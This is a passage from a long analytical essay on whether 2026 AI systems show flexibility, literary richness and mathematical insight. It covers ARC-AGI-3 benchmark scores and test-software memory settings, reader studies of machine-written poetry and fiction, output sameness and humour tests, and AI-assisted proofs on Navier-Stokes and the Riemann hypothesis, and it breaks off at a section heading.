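The foundation paid members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. According to the paper, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions. No one saw the same game twice. A game qualified only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level.

When the foundation describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by humans, it means that at least one person solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. Across all 25 games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

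The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, which allowed luck to affect it. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blind, and those who chose wrongly could not achieve the lowest count however well they played afterwards. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player. It also raised the limit for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, because a player who beat the baseline on every level but one could not score 100. Together, the changes added about half a percentage point to scores. A machine can now reach 100 per cent without matching the baseline on every level.

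The median is still a demanding standard, because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. OpenAI's July 2026 blog post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* estimates from the published game records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. A machine that scores 100 per cent has therefore done much better than the typical tester.

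In another way the baseline is too easy. The testers earned $5 for each game they completed and had about 20 minutes for each, so they had good reason to save time but little reason to save actions. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working out what it does. The testers would probably have used fewer actions if each key press had reduced their pay.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

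In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any frontier model on ARC-AGI-3, at 0.5 per cent. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. The later models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize reviewed 160 games played by these two models and attributed their failures to recurring reasoning errors.

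Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives the results on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. Each column is for a different version of the test software.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
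| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation announced its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent, and that Fable 5.2 led on the standard software.

The foundation also ran a contest for programs that work without an internet connection, which rules out the big commercial models. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. It used an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit on a single graphics card, and ran for nine hours. The program tests guesses about a game in short bursts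 of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code, and its weights don't change in response to the test games. Frieder credits the score to many design choices rather than any single one. The entry shows that near-human play no longer needs a data centre, though some of the suppleness belongs to the people who built the system for this contest.

### What the model is allowed to remember

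The two versions of the software differ in memory. The standard software discards the model's private step-by-step reasoning after every move and keeps only the visible reply, in which the model can leave notes for itself. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning in a form that only the model's maker can read. It also replaces the older part of the record with a summary when the record gets too long (compaction).

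OpenAI made the case for these features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The company argued that without its earlier reasoning, Sol had to work out the game afresh at each move. The standard software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A full screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 screens. With both features switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI pointed out that its products work this way and that it had trained the model to do so.

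Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he was content with general settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

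The objection is that the score is then due to the software around the model. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the clearest result is that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard software. TNW also rightly complains that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different software. In the standard software, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

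But the Adapter only lets the model keep what it has worked out, as every human tester could. It contains nothing about the games and doesn't tell the model to look for objects, test guesses or plan ahead. A person who forgot their reasoning after each key press would do badly at these games, and nobody would conclude that they were inflexible. So the Adapter score is the better measure of suppleness, because the standard score also measures skill at writing notes to oneself. The foundation has a reason to want both scores, since it thinks a truly general system should cope with either setup.

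Astra's standard scores suggest that the notes matter a lot. It got 35.2 per cent with no reasoning effort and only 17.5 per cent with low effort. A likely explanation is that a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the software keeps. In the Adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference, and every score was between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. Extra computing before each move therefore added very little once the model could remember, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Astra wins by sheer calculation.

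Software that does contain a strategy can raise scores sharply. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent. But people supplied the method, and the system replayed any game on which it scored below 80 and kept the better result, which no human tester could do. Such gains may also not carry over to other games. When the foundation tested software from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game and stayed at 0 on another.

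### How Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the September runs, Astra in the Adapter at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the organisers had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. They now report that this is still true of brute-force programs, but that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

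Astra's notes partly show how it did this. In one game the player has to lengthen and shorten coloured bars, and Astra invented a shorthand for these moves. For example, it wrote the three-step plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In other notes, it recorded which cell to click for each operation, or the turn number and the player's position, direction and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but less precisely.

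These notes separate the rules from the current position, which lets a player carry what it learned on one level into the next. A model that only reacted to the look of the screen would have no use for them. The notes don't prove that Astra used them to choose its moves. But it also finished the later levels, which depend on combining earlier lessons, in fewer actions than people did, and it is hard to see how it could do that without something like a working model of the game.

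In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For the maze game, Astra wrote a route-finder, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and wrote another program to check its predictions against the screen. In effect, Astra worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game and then built a program to play it, like a small version of Deep Blue. Fast calculation helped, but only after Astra had decided what to calculate. The human testers had neither code nor a scratch pad, so this trial is weak evidence of how Astra compares with people.

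None of this came from a study of the brain. Psychology did shape the test, since the designers limited the games to what they call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that some things are inside others and that some things pursue goals. The systems of Frieder and of Zeng and colleagues come closest to copying a human method, because they use a routine of guessing, testing and revising taken from the practice of science.

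### What a game costs

Astra's best runs cost $18,817 in the Adapter and $26,098 on the standard software, or about $342 and $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. Before bonuses, Astra therefore cost roughly 27 to 37 times as much per attempt. The gap is smaller per finished game, because people often failed. If they finished 42 per cent of attempts, as on the public games, ARC Prize paid about $35 for each finished game.

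The machine looks far worse when its price is compared with the cost of the energy a brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. ARC Prize prices that at 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents a game. The machine's $342 a game is about half a million times as much, but that is a company's selling price, which also covers chips, buildings and staff, while the brain's figure covers only electricity. The offline contest allows a fairer comparison. A graphics card of the kind Frieder used draws at most about 600 watts, so in nine hours it uses no more than 5.4 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about a dollar at the same rate. That is still well above what a brain would need for the same games.

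These cost figures matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to employ a person or a machine, but they have no bearing on whether the machine is flexible. Someone who solves an unfamiliar puzzle has adapted equally well however much it cost to support them while they solved it.

### Prior training and closed worlds

The model's prior training is a more serious problem, because it counts under Chollet's own definition. If two players master a game in the same number of actions, the one with far more relevant practice is the less efficient learner. Action counts measure only the experience a player gains inside the game, not the trillions of words a language model reads beforehand or any practice it has had on invented games of the same kind. The foundation thinks developers probably trained on lookalikes of the earlier puzzles, and they could do the same here. The foundation tried to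 guard against this by making the private games different from the public ones, but general habits, such as clicking everything once on the first level, would still carry over.

People also bring prior experience to these games. They have handled objects for decades, and many have played a lot of video games, but a language model has read far more than any of them. So Astra's results show that the trained model is supple within games of this kind, but not that the whole process that produced it learns as efficiently as a child does.

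The games are also closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, the goal never changes, and nothing happens while the player thinks. Someone starting a new job or arriving in a foreign city can't rely on any of this, and may never find out whether they have succeeded. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and does not regard Astra as AGI. The designers also knew the games' solutions in advance. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether a machine can come up with new ideas.

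## Poetry, fiction and humour judged by readers

Writing is a better place than a game to look for richness, because two fine poems on the same subject may have little else in common. It is also harder to score, because a poem has no equivalent of finishing a level in ARC-AGI-3. Researchers have mostly asked readers whether they can tell machine writing from human writing, and which they like better. A forged poem can fool everyone, and greeting-card verse can please more people than a sonnet by John Donne, so neither answer is a reliable measure of richness. The answers also don't show whether a thousand machine texts are as varied as a thousand human ones.

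### ChatGPT against Shakespeare

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known test of machine poetry in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky. Davis (2024) notes in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that they kept the first five poems for each poet, good or bad. Each participant read five real poems by one poet and the five imitations, and guessed which were which.

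In an experiment described in Nature Asia's press release *AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる* ("People prefer AI-generated poems to human ones"), 1,634 people judged whether poems were written by humans or AI. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, quotes their accuracy as 46.6 per cent, slightly worse than chance. The five poems that readers thought least likely to be by humans were all by human poets.

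In a second experiment, Porter and Machery asked another 696 people to rate poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. They told some that a person had written the poems, others that an AI had, and the rest nothing. Those told that an AI had written the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the qualities, regardless of who or what had actually written them. Those told nothing preferred the AI poems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data in *Beauty Is Human* and found that the average rating for how good the poems were was 5.30 out of 7 for the AI poems and 4.18 for the human ones.

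Porter and Machery attribute the result to the imitations being easier to understand. They conveyed a mood or an image at once, while the real poems reward a kind of study that casual readers have no time for. Participants were more likely to complain that a human poem didn't make sense. They also expected to like human poetry better, so when they enjoyed a poem they took it as a sign that a person had written it. About 90 per cent of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, but the more experienced readers did no better.

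The reanalysis fits this explanation. For each extra point readers gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human, and the effect was almost the same for AI poems as for human ones. But poems presented as a named poet's scored 0.81 points higher than poems presented as an AI's, so some readers may have enjoyed a poem more because they had already decided it was human.

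Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts the explanation but not the paper's title, which calls the poems "indistinguishable". He found a rule that classifies a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right for about 88 per cent of the human poems and about 88 per cent of ChatGPT's. He devised it after seeing the poems, but it also correctly classified as human 85 per cent of the 702 poems in an anthology. So the readers failed to distinguish the poems because they didn't know what to look for, and Davis thinks a few examples of each kind would have taught them.

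### Readers who know poetry

ChatGPT-3.5 is now four years old, and most of its judges rarely read verse. Later studies used better-informed readers, who did little better. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry and AI writing recognised about 45 per cent of the AI poems and 42.5 per cent of the human ones. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers each judged 600 classical Chinese poems. All four had more than ten years of schooling in such literature, but their judgements were unreliable. Some detection programs did better than these readers, which again suggests that the poems differ in ways readers miss.

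In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) gave the machine more human help, running a seven-month poetry workshop in Hebrew for GPT-4. In each session they introduced a principle, had the model draft poems, criticised the drafts and asked for revisions. The model then wrote a summary to use in later sessions. GPT-4 chose the pen name Naomi Efron, and a commercial publisher brought out a book of its poems. Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged three of its poems and three by established poets. They labelled the human poems as human 54 per cent of the time and the AI poems as human 52 per cent of the time. With only 150 judgements of human poems and 150 of AI poems, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart.

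GPT-4 never learned to maintain rhyme and metre in Hebrew. Tohar and colleagues suggest that a system which predicts the next word can't plan a rhyme, but this can't fully explain the failure, because nearly all of ChatGPT-3.5's English imitations rhymed. GPT-4 may have been trained on much less Hebrew verse than English.

None of these studies used leading poets or critics, and they measured whether readers could recognise the machine's work, not how good it was. Readers who can't tell which of two poems a machine wrote may still think one is much better.

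### Literary prose before and after fine-tuning

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, directly compared the quality of human and machine writing. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing. These writers and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors. Each received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the required content.

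The researchers then fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model for each of 30 authors from the group, training it further on that author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the author's model to turn the summary back into the excerpt. They left the passages that the writers and models had to recreate out of the training data.

The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written them. The paper reports the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI's excerpt 74 per cent of the time, the odds of choosing it are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the odds of choosing the human one are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8, which makes the preference sound stronger than "three times out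 of four". The table gives both odds ratios and percentages. The paper states the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and those for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios.

| AI excerpts | Judged on | Trained writers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | likeness to the author | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Prompted only | quality | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
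| Fine-tuned | likeness to the author | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |
| Fine-tuned | quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict, but their preference for the machine's writing on quality was slight, with a margin of error from about 52 to 63 per cent. General readers already leaned towards the machine before fine-tuning. Similarly, in a blind New York Times quiz cited in the paper, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

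The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the experts reached 0.41 on the quality of prompted excerpts and 0.67 on fine-tuned ones, while the general readers reached 0.08 and 0.12. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), examines the reasons readers gave, using an earlier group of 131 general readers. The general readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Experts discussed the narrator's voice, the choice of images and whether the prose explained too much.

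The experts seem to have disliked the prompted excerpts partly for their clichés. The detection program Pangram flagged 97 per cent of those excerpts as AI writing, and the higher the probability it gave that an excerpt was AI writing, the less the experts liked it. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of that link. Pangram flagged only 3 per cent of the excerpts from fine-tuned models, and for these, clichés no longer explained any measurable part of the experts' choices.

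### Richness or a borrowed voice?

The fine-tuned models beat people who were imitating an author, but the quality test didn't compare them with the author. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out the original passages because readers might have recognised them. So the study shows that a model trained on all of Marilynne Robinson's books can imitate her slightly better than a gifted young writer with 20 samples, but not that the model writes as well as she does.

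The two competing Robinson passages share a longed-for berry, the vanished Sylvie and a statue of a woman because the task's summary supplied them. The model contributed the sentences, including one in which Sylvie's absence is "so full of longing it became a presence". An expert praised that sentence's rhythm. Picking words that suit one author and not another takes skill and subtlety, but the ideas came from Robinson's book and the voice from her complete works.

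The models didn't just copy the passages they had to recreate. Their excerpts scored between 0.16 and 0.23 against the originals on a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. They could still have borrowed from other texts, since *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models can reproduce long passages of existing books.

Human writers also imitate. The novelist Benjamin Nugent has said he spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders. Imitation is a normal stage in learning to write, so it would be unfair to dismiss the models' work for being imitative. But writers are expected to go on to develop an original voice, and this experiment didn't require the models to produce one. It tested style in page-length passages and hardly tested richness.

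### Time is a river

A model's texts can look very alike when read side by side. Davis noticed that all five of ChatGPT's imitations of T. S. Eliot contain the word "city" or "cityscape". Tohar and colleagues had to remove near-duplicates from a set of 30 Hebrew poems before testing them.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this sameness on a large scale. They took 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They report results for 25 models in detail. A separate program turned each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers compared pairs of responses using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.

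Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the program assigned (0.8, 0.6) to "time is a river", (0.6, 0.8) to "time is a stream" and (1, 0) to "time is a thief". As vectors, these lists all have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. River and stream score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, river and thief score 0.8, and stream and thief score 0.6. The average is 0.79, just below the 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues use as a mark of heavy repetition.

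For 79 per cent of requests, a single model's 50 responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests, so low scores are expected. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them also scored above 0.8. A high score may therefore reflect only a shared subject and format.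 The original study's pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the claim that metaphors about time form just two groups, rivers and weavers. They collected 750 from 15 newer models and had another model label what each compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the responses, followed by a long list of rarer images, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Many of the rarer images, however, came from responses that offered several metaphors. When a model gave only one, it chose the river 85 per cent of the time. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this result exaggerates how repetitive the models usually are.

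Neither study asked people for metaphors about time, so these figures don't show how far the models fall short of human variety. Many people would also say "river", though perhaps not four in five. Measuring the difference would require putting the same requests to a few hundred people.

One way to get more variety from a model is to change how it picks each word. Jiang and colleagues tried a method called min-p, which adjusts how unlikely a word may be according to how confident the model is. The share of scores above 0.8 fell only to 61 per cent. They concluded that better training would have to be part of the solution, but they didn't test any. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may be a poor method, and report that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety.

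That result is plausible, because the menus show that the models can produce other images but favour the river. The models fine-tuned on novelists' work suggest that training can change such habits too, although Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't measure variety. But more variety doesn't necessarily mean more richness. A model that compared time to a random noun would score very well on variety, so someone still has to judge whether the unusual answers are any good.

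### Getting the joke

Changing one word can ruin a joke, so humour is a good test of subtlety. Every week The New Yorker prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) turned more than a decade of these contests into three tasks. A model has to pick the caption written for a cartoon from a set that includes captions from other contests, tell a finalist from a caption that didn't make the final, and explain why a good caption is funny. Matching requires the least subtlety, because a caption written for another cartoon is usually obviously wrong. In the second task, both captions fit the picture, and the model has to judge which is funnier.

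*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests, reports that GPT-4 Turbo picked the funnier of two cartoon captions about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It then makes the task harder by mixing one of a contest's ten best captions with the ten ranked 1,000th to 1,009th, which reduces the chance of guessing correctly to one in eleven. The models read a description of the cartoon instead of seeing it, and the right answer is the caption that a crowd of voters found funniest. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

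A prompt can make a joke easier to explain. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) prints a prompt about a cartoon in which a hand reaches out of a cloud wearing Groucho Marx glasses and gives a man a tablet. The model correctly explains that the cartoon mixes the story of Moses with slapstick. But the prompt already mentioned Moses, God and the glasses, identified the disguise as the odd detail, and included the fact that the caption had won. Someone who had missed the joke could write a decent explanation from that. A more revealing test would be to change a word so that the caption no longer works and see whether the model detects it.

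None of the three tasks involves writing a joke. One of the trained writers whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed said the AI excerpts read like the work of "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony", which the writer had not thought possible. A remark about a few short imitations is weak evidence that models can be funny. Sameness should also harm jokes more than other writing, since few jokes are still funny to someone who has heard them before. A fair test would have people and current models caption new cartoons, have the same crowd rate all the captions, and count how many repeat the same idea.

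### Does somebody have to have lived it?

Jefferson would not have accepted a machine's sonnet unless felt emotion had produced it. Several of the writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study took a similar view after learning that they had preferred a machine's prose. One said that writing is "a way of seeing or a way of thinking" and that AI eliminates this. Another expected more demand for fiction rooted in the author's own life, and a third said that people buy a book expecting it to come from another mind.

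Someone who has nursed a dying parent will have noticed things that others wouldn't think to put in a story, and Kapor argued that people never write down most of this knowledge. If he is right, machine writing should lack some of this detail, and a careful reader should be able to notice without knowing who wrote it. The blind tests have found little sign of this, but they favoured the machine because the passages were short and a human author had supplied the events. A whole novel, invented by the model and set somewhere that few people have written about, would be a much better test.

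Human writers also sometimes write about experiences they haven't had. Ian McEwan's novel *Atonement* drew heavily on a memoir by Lucilla Andrews. A rich text may need somebody's experience behind it, but that experience need not be the writer's, and language models have been trained on many memoirs.

The rest of the argument is about who made the work. When Porter and Machery changed only the label on a poem, its ratings changed, though the human label also carried a famous name, which must have helped. Chen and colleagues found something similar in a test of 50 pictures. Of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and most of those thought a person had made it.

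Readers can still reasonably care who the writer is. A memoir of an illness that nobody had is false, however well it reads, and a reader who took comfort from it has grounds for feeling cheated. That complaint is about honesty, and it would apply equally to a human author who had made the illness up.

Tohar and colleagues blur the distinction between the writing and the writer when they discuss Naomi Efron's poems. One poem begins, "The first time I said 'I', it sounded like someone else", and others describe a mother and her daughter. They argue that such self-reference and emotion further narrow the difference between humans and machines. These features do make the writing more alike, but novelists often invent first-person narrators, and readers don't conclude from the word "I" that the narrator exists.

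## Mathematical discovery in 2026 as search or insight

Readers can settle whether a proof is valid more easily than whether a poem is rich. In 2026 AI systems proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called one of these results a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the chess computer that beat Kasparov by search. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that another might be mathematics' Move 37, after a strange and brilliant move by DeepMind's Go program in 2016 that is famous because it looked like an idea.

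Trying every possible sequence of steps would not have worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof offers 30 possible next steps at every point, and that 10,000 machines each test a million sequences a second for 88 hours. They would test about 3 × 10^15 sequences, enough to cover every proof of ten steps. But there are about 10^148 possible proofs of a hundred steps, and the proofs of 2026 are far longer. Something has to pick out the few steps worth trying, as AlphaZero's network does in chess, and the dispute is over whether that counts as insight.

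Four signs would suggest that a machine's mathematical discovery involved insight as well as search: a construction nobody had used before, a proof that people can shorten and teach, few dead ends, and a method that works on other problems. Each sign can mislead. For example, a lucky search can find a new construction, and human mathematicians spend years in dead ends without anyone doubting that they think.

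### How Lean checks a proof

The three most famous proofs of the year each came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura released Lean as open source in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, you start with 2k and 2m and must find a number whose double is their sum. You give k + m and cite the rule that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of Lean's logic. If you give k × m instead, it rejects the proof.

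The kernel can't check whether you have proved the statement you meant to prove, so people have to check that separately. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did so for one proof. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written programs checked the steps.

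This checking is purely fast calculation, and its result doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote none of the mathematics apart from a one-line statement of the goal. This took a great deal of skilled work, but Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. Lean's kernel would also have accepted the same file if Claude had come up with every idea in it.

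### A hundred agent-years on fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether the equations can "blow up" and give an infinite speed after a finite time. A much simpler equation shows what blowing up means. If a speed v grows at the rate v², so that

dv/dt = v²

and it starts at 1, then v = 1/(1 − t). The speed is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and infinite at time 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against this by evening out differences in speed, and nobody could show whether it always wins.

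On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth outside force can drive the equations to blow up. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is some 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent working without a break, so speed and numbers clearly mattered. But agent-hours are less uniform than chess positions. One agent may spend an hour on a well-chosen attempt while another repeats a third agent's mistake, and both hours add the same amount to the total.

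The central idea may have come from human mathematicians. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster had posted his own progress on the problem hours before OpenAI's announcement. He was working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. If the proof does follow that method, it builds on human work whoever is right, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been constructing forced blow-ups for several years.

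The approach later produced what Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes as a stronger result. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced it on 20 November. Their proof, which also relied heavily on AI, needs no outside force.

### Alpöge and Claude on the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function:

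ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum works only for some values of s, but mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers. It encodes the prime numbers, and the places where it equals zero determine how evenly the primes are spread. In 1859, Riemann proposed that all the zeros except some trivial ones lie on a single line, where the real part of s is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he was right, the count of primes stays as close as possible to its expected value. Below a trillion, for example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the standard estimate is off by about 38,000.

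David Platt and Tim Trudgian had already applied fast computer calculation to the Riemann hypothesis. They showed that about the first twelve trillion nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, but this doesn't prove that the rest do.

Alpöge and Claude's argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented around 1969 for a related problem, in which the numbers form a finite set. To find an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, with each zero repeated many times, just as (x − 3)² has a double zero at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If there are N solutions and each is a zero repeated M times, then N × M can't exceed d, so N is at most d/M. The method depends on these repeats, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of them.

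Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints much of Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas, one of them already new, that had worked together in a simplified setting. He steered the work to the right full-scale version of that setting, and then "Claude began to leave me in awe". He says this happened tens of times and gives one example. To imitate Stepanov's repeats, Claude proposed a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have √X links, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand.

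That sounds like an idea rather than a longer version of a known calculation, and Alpöge, who had planned since his student days to work on the problem, plainly didn't expect it. His working for the company that makes Claude is a reason for caution, but he was also giving away credit for the thing he had most wanted to do. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. So the insight was probably shared. Alpöge chose where to look, and Claude found a way through an area of number theory that he admits he hadn't mastered.

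The proof also meets the test of use in other problems. Alpöge's timeline begins with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI had announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so a person and another company's model were able to build on a tool from OpenAI's model within six weeks. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by then AI had also proved that no nontrivial zero lies more than 3/8 from the critical line. Nobody had previously proved a bound below 1/2.

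### Dead ends and control cases

In an earlier attempt, in August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but produced a weaker result about the zeros, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the request. Anthropic describes the session as a single 54-hour conversation. A coordinating copy of Claude did almost no mathematics itself. It sent out other copies, each with a written brief that set a target and usually gave the coordinator's forecast of the outcome.

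Each brief also required a control case. Some functions closely resemble the zeta function but have zeros off the line. An argument that would also prove the hypothesis for one of them must contain a mistake, so a quick check against such a function can rule out a bad idea before anyone spends hours on it. Human number theorists use the same check. It is evaluation in the sense that matters here, a way to judge an idea without working out all its consequences.

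According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, the successful agent received its brief at 21:29 and wrote out the whole argument in one go at 23:48, after about 37 minutes of near-silence. It then ranked the ways the argument might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new". The coordinator's first reaction was that the argument was probably wrong.

Two hours and nineteen minutes is not long for a new theorem about the zeta function, but the agent may have made any number of failed attempts during that silence, and other agents were following other briefs at the same time. The total number of attempts is even less clear for OpenAI, which released 372 results on 6 October. Unless we know how many problems its models failed on, we can't judge how well they choose what to try.

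### From 17 million lines to 76,000

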